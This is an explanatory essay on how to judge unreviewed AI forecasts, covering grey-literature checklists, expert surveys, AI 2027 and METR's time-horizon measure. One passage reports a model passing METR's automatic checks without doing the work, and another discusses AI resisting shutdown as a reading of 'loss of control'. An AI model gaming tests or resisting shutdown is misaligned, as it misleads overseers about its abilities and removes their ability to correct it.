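# Judging AI forecasts published without peer review, and how they shape expectations

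## What these forecasts are, and the criteria proposed for judging them

An AI forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some future date, or how it will affect jobs, markets or national security. Scientists, company executives, investors and amateurs all make them, and few of the influential ones go through a journal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues surveyed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They found most of the literature on research groups' blogs, discussion forums and prediction websites. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of when AI might transform the economy, which they call the most influential model of its type, appeared as a draft on the web forum LessWrong. Other forecasts reach the public through newsletters, company blogs, investor letters and posts on X.

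An unreviewed forecast is a prediction published without peer review by a journal or academic conference, even if it was checked in other ways. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who recommend publishing it, rejecting it or asking for changes.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, which its author may or may not present as likely. Most timelines aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI, ranging from systems that match a typical worker in most professions to systems that change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

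Careful forecasters spread probability over many years, so two different dates can summarise the same forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 48% over the following decades. The mode, the most likely date, is 2028. The median, the date with equal probability before and after it, falls in 2030, because the running total passes 50% in that year. A reporter who quotes the mode will make this forecaster seem to expect AGI sooner than one who quotes the median.

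### How forecasters arrive at a prediction

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting methods into statistical ones, which start from numbers, and judgmental ones, which start from people's opinions. It puts scenario writing in neither group.

The simplest statistical method is trend extrapolation, which means plotting a quantity over the years and extending the line. It has one famous success in AI. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The best-known trend today comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues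 estimate that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If that trend continues, AI systems will complete week-long pieces of a project by the late 2020s, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent trend holds.

A simulation model adds a mechanism to the curve. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, updated such a model in December 2025. In this model, AI systems help with AI research, so the next systems arrive sooner. Members of the group had already written the best-known narrative scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), which presents that feedback loop as a story.

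Surveys and forecasting platforms collect people's judgements. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter probabilities, the median predicted date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. However, the site's resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding whether a predicted event has happened) are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

Executives usually support their forecasts with a reason rather than a calculation. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He reasoned that AI that is good at coding and research will help build its successors. Sceptics make the same kind of statement. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years "if not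 a decade", and possibly much longer. Investors and consultants also publish forecasts in notes for clients and subscribers. Citrini, an investment research firm, published an essay in 2026 about an economy in which AI displaces office workers.

Many forecasts mix these methods. *AI 2027* is a story, but it came with a separate timelines model that relies on METR's trend. A reader who wants to dispute the date has to find out whether it depends on the story, the model or the trend.

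### What peer review can and cannot check

In its *Excellence in Peer Review* checklist, Taylor & Francis asks its journals' reviewers to check whether someone else could replicate a new method, whether the author compared it with existing ones, whether important references are missing, and whether an overview of the field is balanced. A reviewer who checks these points carefully can catch an author who fitted a curve to hand-picked points, cited a source that does not support the claim, or drew a conclusion stronger than the results.

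Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2047. Reviewers could examine how the team drew its sample and worded its questions, but they could not check whether that date is right. Publication in a journal therefore makes it more credible that researchers gave this answer, but adds little evidence that the answer is correct. The results also took two years to appear, in a field where four leading companies released major new models within 25 days while Sarma and colleagues were writing their own report.

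Work published outside journals may still have been carefully reviewed. The RAND report is a good but unusual example, because language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of its text from outlines by the lead researcher. The human authors then corrected the drafts, which contained misattributed quotations, references to papers that did not exist and claims stronger than their sources supported. Each author separately checked every reference. RAND's quality-assurance staff reviewed the report, and the people thanked for feedback include both Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread through the economy slowly.

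That is more checking than many journal articles get. Even so, all these readers missed an inconsistency in how the report defines HLMI. In the summary it means machines that outperform people at every task, but in the later chapters it means machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The authors link both definitions to the Grace survey, though the two describe quite different targets. The error does little harm to the report's argument, but it suggests that readers should ask what a check covered as well as whether there was one.

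### Four sets of criteria

Librarians faced the problem of judging such material long before AI forecasters did. They call it grey literature: reports, theses, conference papers and other documents that commercial publishers do not control. Tyndall (2010), in the *AACODS Checklist*, sorted the questions a reader should put to it under six headings, whose initials make up the name:

- Authority: who is responsible for the content, what are their qualifications and earlier work, and do others cite them?
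- Accuracy: does the work have a stated aim and method, does it keep to them, and do credible sources support it?
- Coverage: does the author state the limits of the work?
- Objectivity: is the author's standpoint clear, and is the presentation balanced?
- Date: does the item carry a date that fits its content?
- Significance: does it add something, and has it influenced others?

Tyndall's checklist works well for a first pass over an unfamiliar website, and its heading on dates matters more in AI than in most fields. But Tyndall wrote it for documents about the present and the past, and none of its questions concerns probabilities, resolution criteria or how the author's earlier predictions turned out. A reader could give the same answers for two forecasts twenty years apart. The last heading can also mislead, because it gives credit for influence and a forecast can be very influential and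 wrong. The questions on objectivity don't cover financial interests, but the checklist for expert opinion from JBI, an organisation that writes guidance on evidence in health care, has the reader consider whether a paper's position serves an institution or a financial objective.

J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School worked with 40 specialists and 123 reviewers to condense research on forecasting into a handbook of principles, and then into software for auditing forecasts against them. An auditor scores the forecasting procedure on each principle from −2 (fails to comply) to +2 (complies), or marks the principle as irrelevant or impossible to rate. The principles include disclosing methods fully, describing the forecasters' possible biases, testing a model on data not used to build it, keeping methods simple, and damping trends towards no change when uncertainty is high. By Armstrong's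 account, 31 of the 140 principles have strong empirical support, and some of the rest are common sense.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, applied the tool to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for governments. Of the 127 principles they considered relevant to the chapter in which the IPCC evaluated its climate models, they found enough information to rate 89 and counted 72 violations, 60 of them clear. They concluded from this that claims that the Earth will warm deserve no more credence than claims that it will cool.

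The audit had obvious weaknesses. The two people who wrote it were its only raters, both had helped to develop the software, and each spent about an hour on the scoring. They had invited others to repeat the exercise, but nobody had done so. Gavin Schmidt (2007), a climate modeller, objected in a mocking blog post, *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, that they had read only one chapter and consulted no modelling group. (They had sent a questionnaire to 240 experts, mostly IPCC authors and reviewers, but only to ask which forecasts were most credible.) He also pointed out that they had marked the models down for a lack of tests on fresh data when such tests existed, including a forecast of the cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, and that the IPCC's projections had already been more accurate than an assumption of no change. Schmidt scored the audit on six principles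 of his own and reported an average of −1.66, an error that a reviewer might have caught, since his six scores average −1.33.

Observed temperatures have since supported Schmidt's position. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared observed warming with models from 1970 to 2007 and found the models skilful. According to Skeptical Science, a website on climate research, 10 of the 17 projections matched observations without adjustment, four ran too warm and three too cool. Agreement improved once the team allowed for wrong assumptions about emissions, which depend on human behaviour rather than physics. Schmidt was a co-author, so the study is not independent of the dispute, but anyone can check the temperatures. A procedure can apparently fail most of the audit and still forecast well, and nobody has shown how to convert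 an audit score into an expected error.

The audit is still relevant to AI forecasters. Schmidt defended climate models by citing physical theory and tests against events outside the models' original data. AGI timelines have no comparable theory, and Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested the two most influential timeline models. The principles on disclosure and testing therefore matter more for AI than they did for climate science. The advice to damp trends looks weaker. A forecaster who had applied it to METR's time horizons in early 2025 would have forecast too low, because growth sped up. Green and Armstrong's principle that unaided expert judgement has no value would rule out both Amodei's and LeCun's forecasts, along with most of the others policymakers now read.

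Armstrong, writing in The Washington Times (2013), objected that the IPCC's authors called their projections "scenarios" while others used them as forecasts. The same can happen with an AI scenario, which its author may offer as one possibility among many while readers plan around its dates.

In *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong (a different Armstrong), Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a scheme specifically for judging AI predictions. They first classify the claim, because timelines, scenarios, plans and general statements about the nature of AI need different tests. Next they identify the method behind it: a causal model, a trend without a causal model, a comparison with similar past cases, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of experts or non-experts. Then they restate the prediction so that events could prove it wrong,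 and look for unstated assumptions. They applied the scheme to five well-known cases, including the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field and Ray Kurzweil's predictions from 1999. They found that experts were overconfident and that explicit models did better than judgement alone.

The scheme is good at identifying philosophical arguments presented as predictions. It works less well for current work, in which models and judgement are harder to separate. Cotra's model, for instance, depends heavily on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and such estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Its result is hard to classify as "causal model" or "expert judgement", and the choice changes how much trust it earns. The scheme also leaves out what an author stands to gain.

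*Reasoning Transparency* (2017) advises writers on how to produce research reports that a busy reader can weigh without redoing the research. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He recommends that authors open with their main conclusions, mark which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support it has. That support can be a close study of the evidence, a skim or a hunch, as long as the author says which. He also recommends sharing data and code where possible.

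Several AI forecasters state their assumptions openly and label their guesses as guesses. This makes their work far easier to criticise, but the guesses are no better supported as a result. Cotra's assumptions were open to inspection from the start, but independent replication did not follow. Openness can also mislead readers slightly, because a long, hedged document with public code looks more rigorous than a two-line post even when both rest on the same intuition.

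For AI forecasts, the useful parts of these lists reduce to seven questions:

1. What does the author predict? A usable answer has a level of ability or an event, a date or a spread of dates, and resolution criteria.
2. From what data? Measurements of today's systems may cover only a narrow slice of what the author predicts.
3. By what model do the data turn into a date, and how far does the date move when someone changes the assumptions?
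4. What is the author's record on earlier predictions, misses included?
5. Who is the author, and does their expertise lie in AI, in forecasting or in the industry that AI is supposed to change?
6. What does the author gain if people believe the forecast? Money is the obvious case; reputation and a political cause count as well.
7. Who has checked the work, what exactly did they check, and could they have published an unfavourable answer?

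## What exactly is predicted

### Two questions, 69 years apart

Changing how the event is worded can move an AI forecast by decades. The clearest case comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, held in autumn 2023, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading venues in the previous year. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks. Another was about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

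The researchers gave even odds that machines will be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) by 2047, but even odds that machines will be able to do every occupation (full automation of labour) only by 2116. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Both years come from an average of many researchers' forecasts, and neither is a typical researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the average curve reaches 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

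The team also asked for the numbers in two ways. Half the respondents received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a year for each. Both groups were given the same definition of HLMI, but respondents given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away (roughly 2057), while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away (roughly 2040). Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

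They do not know what causes the larger gap between tasks and occupations either, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only the people asked about labour began by considering particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and naming an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. They most often named one in computing or mathematics, close to their own work, and thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates later. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake in their RAND report, where they describe the labour estimate as requiring economic deployment as well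 as capability. The question's wording rules out that reading.

A writer who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 has therefore made a large choice for the reader. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends merging the two questions and reporting two points on the curve, a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This summarizes researchers' views more fairly, but it assumes that both questions are about the same event, which is in doubt.

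AI Impacts published its fourth survey round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the date for HLMI has moved to 2042 and the date for full automation of labour to 2098, 56 years later. The team collected these answers in December 2024, 21 months before publication, so they predate every AI model released in 2025 and 2026 and don't show what researchers expect now. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies, who are closest to the newest systems, are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the team drew its list.

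A milestone can also keep its name while its definition changes. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that a different team's 2019 follow-up survey reworded the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so plotting the 2019 result on the same line as the other surveys' results compares forecasts of two different events.

### The milestones now in use

AGI has already arrived if it is defined loosely enough. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers online in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said such a system exists. The sample is too small for the percentage to be very reliable. But a researcher who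 says AGI is here and one who expects HLMI in 2042 may fully agree about what today's systems can do.

Three groups whose forecasts circulate widely use more specific milestones. Metaculus runs two AGI questions, a weaker and a stronger one. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts alongside superforecasters, who are generalists who have made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Its latest results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, defines a sequence of milestones that starts with the automation of work inside AI companies. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the group's November 2026 forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

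| Milestone | What has to happen | Forecast made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | A system meets a set of thresholds for ability | August 2028 (July) |
| Metaculus, stronger question | A system meets harder thresholds, including one for robotics | October 2032 (July) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 (April–May) |
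| AI Futures Project, Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all the research and development of an AI company, making its human researchers obsolete | Likely in 2027 (November) |
| AI Futures Project, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (November) |

Metaculus's resolution criteria allow anyone to judge the outcome of each question, but forecasters then predict whether the thresholds will be met rather than what most readers care about. For example, a system that did every desk job superbly but could not control a robot would not resolve the stronger question.

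The Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI are conditional. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year 2050 applies only if that happens. Someone who holds both views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and reaches 50% only in a later year. The institute also asked when an AI model will reach a much narrower milestone, succeeding 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The same experts therefore expect about twenty years between AI that reliably does a day's programming and AI that beats strong professionals at every desk job. A reporter could truthfully present them as expecting rapid or slow progress, depending on which question the reporter chose.

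The AI Futures Project's lowest milestone is the Automated Coder, which the group described in December 2025 as an AI that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) was using a sharper test, which is met when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The new test is easier to meet, since a company could prefer the AI while its engineers still did useful work. But no company is likely to face that choice, so someone would have to judge what the company would have chosen. The Superhuman AI Researcher is similarly hard to judge, because outsiders cannot see how much a company's human researchers still contribute.

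The forecasts in the table differ for reasons besides their definitions. The AI Futures Project's standard of matching the top experts is, if anything, harder to meet than the institute's 90th percentile. Yet the group gives roughly even odds that AI will meet it before 2028, while the institute's experts point to the middle of the century. The two forecasts were made six months apart, which may explain some of the gap. In between, METR published a report on faster progress inside Anthropic that changed several forecasters' minds. The rest of the gap looks like real disagreement about how quickly AI will improve.

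### The most likely year and the middle year

The title of *AI 2027* led many readers to mistake a mode for a median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note on 22 November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, was 2030.

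The mode, or most likely year, comes before the median because these forecasts have a long tail. In December 2025 Lifland gave the automation of coding a 10% chance of happening by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. He therefore put 40% of his probability in the five years before the median and spread another 40% over more than fifty years after it, so no single year in that later period gets much.

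The difference mattered when the group released its new model. A Guardian headline said that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. A Romanian broadcaster, Antena 3, retold the Guardian story in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. The article contrasted 2027 with a new date in the early 2030s, but it also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and quoted Kokotajlo's reply that the group's estimates had been longer than 2027 from the start. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in the coverage, including the suggestion that it had been confident of 2027.

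The complaint is fair on the numbers. Lifland's median moved from 2030 to mid-2032, about two and a half years, while a reader who started from the year in the title would have counted more than five. But AI 2027 had put the modal year in its title, and the clarifying note came more than seven months after publication.

### How likely is a detailed story?

*AI 2027* also invites people to read a scenario as a prediction. It describes its scenario as one of many possible futures, but also as a best guess, and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal. In the story, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, China steals the leading American model, and an arms race follows. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives by early 2028.

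Every event an author adds makes such a story more vivid and less probable. Take a scenario with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, and suppose that no step affects any other. The chance that all ten happen is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107,$$

or about 11%. One doubtful step lowers it sharply. Speaking on the podcast AXRP, in episode *50* (2026), Lifland said that the authors gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in their story develop, because exact goals are so hard to predict. One step at 15% and nine at 80% leave the whole story with a 2% chance.

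This multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, and in most scenarios they are not. If AI does automate coding in 2027, faster AI research becomes more likely, and so does intense interest from governments. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened. With 80% for the first step and 95% for each of the other nine,

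$$0.8 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 0.50,$$

so the same ten-step story now has even odds. Correlation cannot rescue an improbable step, however. A story is never more likely than its least likely part, and Lifland's 10–20% is a ceiling on the full version of *AI 2027* however well the other steps hang together.

A defender can answer that nobody meant every detail as a prediction, and that the scenario stands for a family of similar futures. The central idea, that AI speeds up its own development, would survive if the theft of the American model failed or came a year late. I think this reply is right, but the author then has to say which features define the family. Otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether the forecast was wrong or only a detail was. Many routes could lead to superintelligence by 2028, so critics can't show that the date is wrong just by showing that one story is improbable.

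A scenario can be worth reading even if it is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the contingencies defence planners prepare for, such as a crisis over Taiwan. These contingencies must be plausible and serious, but planners do not wait for agreement on how likely they are. Someone who uses *AI 2027* in this way has no reason to treat its dates as expectations.

In 2026 most of the same team published *AI 2040*, which describes a plan under which countries agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. The blogger W. F. Twyman, who had followed the group's work closely, mistook it for a revised forecast. He reported in *The Good News* that the date had moved from 2027 to 2040, "a grand total change of thirteen years". The year 2040 was part of a future the team wanted governments to choose, not a forecast. By November they were forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027.

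### A claim that someone can settle

A usable forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a judge (a person or a set of resolution criteria). In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander supplies the first three. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that point. A reader can therefore dispute his view of the technology without disputing his view of how fast employers will adopt it. But he names no judge, and it is hard to establish whether an AI is intelligent enough for a job before an employer has tried it.

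Company forecasts tend to be less precise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a critique from an AI safety nonprofit, had to ask what probability Anthropic was assigning to its prediction. Some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, but others don't. If Anthropic kept its most powerful systems for internal use, outsiders might also have to wait to learn whether the prediction came true.

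Lifland was much vaguer in November 2026, when he wrote that he was very worried "humanity might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". The statement has a rough date, but "might" could mean 5% or 60%, and it is unclear what losing control would involve. Zvi records that a commenter known as janus asked whether people who talk this way mean something concrete, such as AI preventing humans from shutting it down. Another commenter, roon, who works at OpenAI, replied that some use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence.

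Using janus's reading, the claim could be rewritten like this:

> There is a 20% chance that, before 1 December 2027, an AI developer or a national government will publicly confirm that it tried to shut down an AI system and failed for at least 30 days. Three people named today, at least one of them a sceptic of short timelines, will decide by majority vote on 1 March 2028. If the public evidence is unclear, the answer counts as no.

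The 20% is a placeholder, since Lifland gave no figure. The rewritten claim is also narrower than his worry. A company might hide such a failure, or people might hand over important decisions to AI so gradually that nobody ever tried to shut anything down. A "no" in March 2028 would count against the rewritten claim but would not prove that humanity had kept control in every sense he meant.

The group's forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 needs less revision. It already includes an event and a date, and the group could replace "likely" with a probability. Whoever judges the forecast would need access to an AI company's internal work.

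## The measurements behind the forecast

Most forecasts about AI start from a measurement of its current abilities. Many recent timelines start from METR's time horizon, so any error in it affects all of them.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a small program of system commands), take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

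Next, METR's researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The calculation excludes failed attempts, and nearly half the attempts at the longer tasks failed (272 of 558). The task lengths therefore reflect only the people who succeeded, and a typical professional might need longer. METR had no timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those lengths.

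Each AI system then attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts, which METR converted to successes and failures. For each system the team fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. For o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, $h$ was about 110 minutes.

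The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives $t = h/4^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.86 (an illustrative value), o3 succeeds 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks and 23% of the time on tasks of more than seven hours.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and the gap can be wider. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest yet, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs dependable work from an AI system. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, points out that neither horizon measures how long the system can work unattended.

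To estimate the error, METR draws thousands of random samples from its tasks and attempts, recalculates the horizon each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. For Opus 4.5, the upper end was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. When a system passes most of the long tasks in the suite, METR has few failures from which to estimate where the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

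In the last step, METR plots the horizons of 12 leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR trusts this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together without changing the slope. This argument is good for models of similar ability but weaker over the whole period, because the two-second horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, and the 110-minute horizon of o3 depend on different tasks.

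### How the measure has held up

AI systems have improved faster than METR could build and time long tasks. By 2026 its suite had grown to 228 tasks, but timing a two-day task takes a specialist two days per attempt, and some attempts fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no valid human timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. That share was about 12% in the first version of the suite. METR leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend line, and its chart ends in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

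METR also corrected its numbers in March 2026, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or roughly two months of progress at the 207-day rate, so it makes little difference to a long-range forecast.

Cheating causes a much bigger problem. An AI system can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the work as intended, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this often enough to make its horizon hard to state. METR's values for the model range from 11.3 hours to over 270, a difference of more than four doublings, depending on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating. METR's resampling cannot capture this uncertainty, because the uncertainty comes from a decision about what counts as success.

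The 2025 paper names no journal or conference that accepted it, so its peer-review status is unconfirmed. METR thanked 22 readers for comments on drafts, including Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose timelines use the result. METR also publishes data, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, to check the work more rigorously than most reviewers would. They reproduced METR's chart and then tried to improve on it.

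METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted success better on data they had left out of the fit. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, started inside the flat stretch, so some of the later growth required less improvement than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

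The measure also depends on whose time METR counts. In a test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A ten-hour horizon in contractor time could therefore be only half an hour to two hours of work for someone who already knows the code. An employer who compares AI with experienced staff will be less impressed than the chart would lead them to expect.

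METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, which rarely comes with automatic scoring and often involves other people or changing conditions. It scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is a reasonable answer to critics who say that progress is confined to tidy problems, though a program had to be able to score even the messiest tasks.

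Some tasks that people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI, while some that would take people a very long time are easy for it. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes this point but also takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. That seems right, as long as readers don't confuse what METR measures with general intelligence. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that many people had taken METR's study to mean AGI within five years, when it showed little about AGI. The article also took the study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That interpretation has held up less well, because progress later sped up.

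### When the test itself is wrong

Audits of two other benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) show how faulty problems can distort a trend. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of these (82 problems) had tests that could mark a correct solution as wrong. Those 82 make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved everything correctly but failed their tests would score about 84%.

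If AI ability rose steadily, scores on such a benchmark would climb and then flatten near 84%, and a forecaster might wrongly report that progress had slowed. Scores can also overstate ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers the expected answer can pass even a faulty test.

METR had checked its trend on SWE-bench Verified, where the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the benchmark's estimates of human time, which appear too low for the easiest problems. The audit is another reason not to put much weight on that check.

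FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch issued a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong, so fixing the key can raise a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. A chart that joins scores from before and after June will make some of these corrections look like progress by the models. Rerunning the older models on the corrected problems avoids this.

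Sarma and colleagues note in their RAND report that even the leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum. They recommend tests with new questions every month and secret problem sets held outside the AI companies.

### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

Many short timelines depend on AI speeding up AI research, but until recently outsiders had little evidence on whether this was happening. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and headcount, and internal surveys, and held about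 15 interviews.

The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating, from the pattern of results, how hard each test is and how capable each AI system is. The index can cover more kinds of test than the time horizon, but its points have no everyday meaning such as hours of work. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

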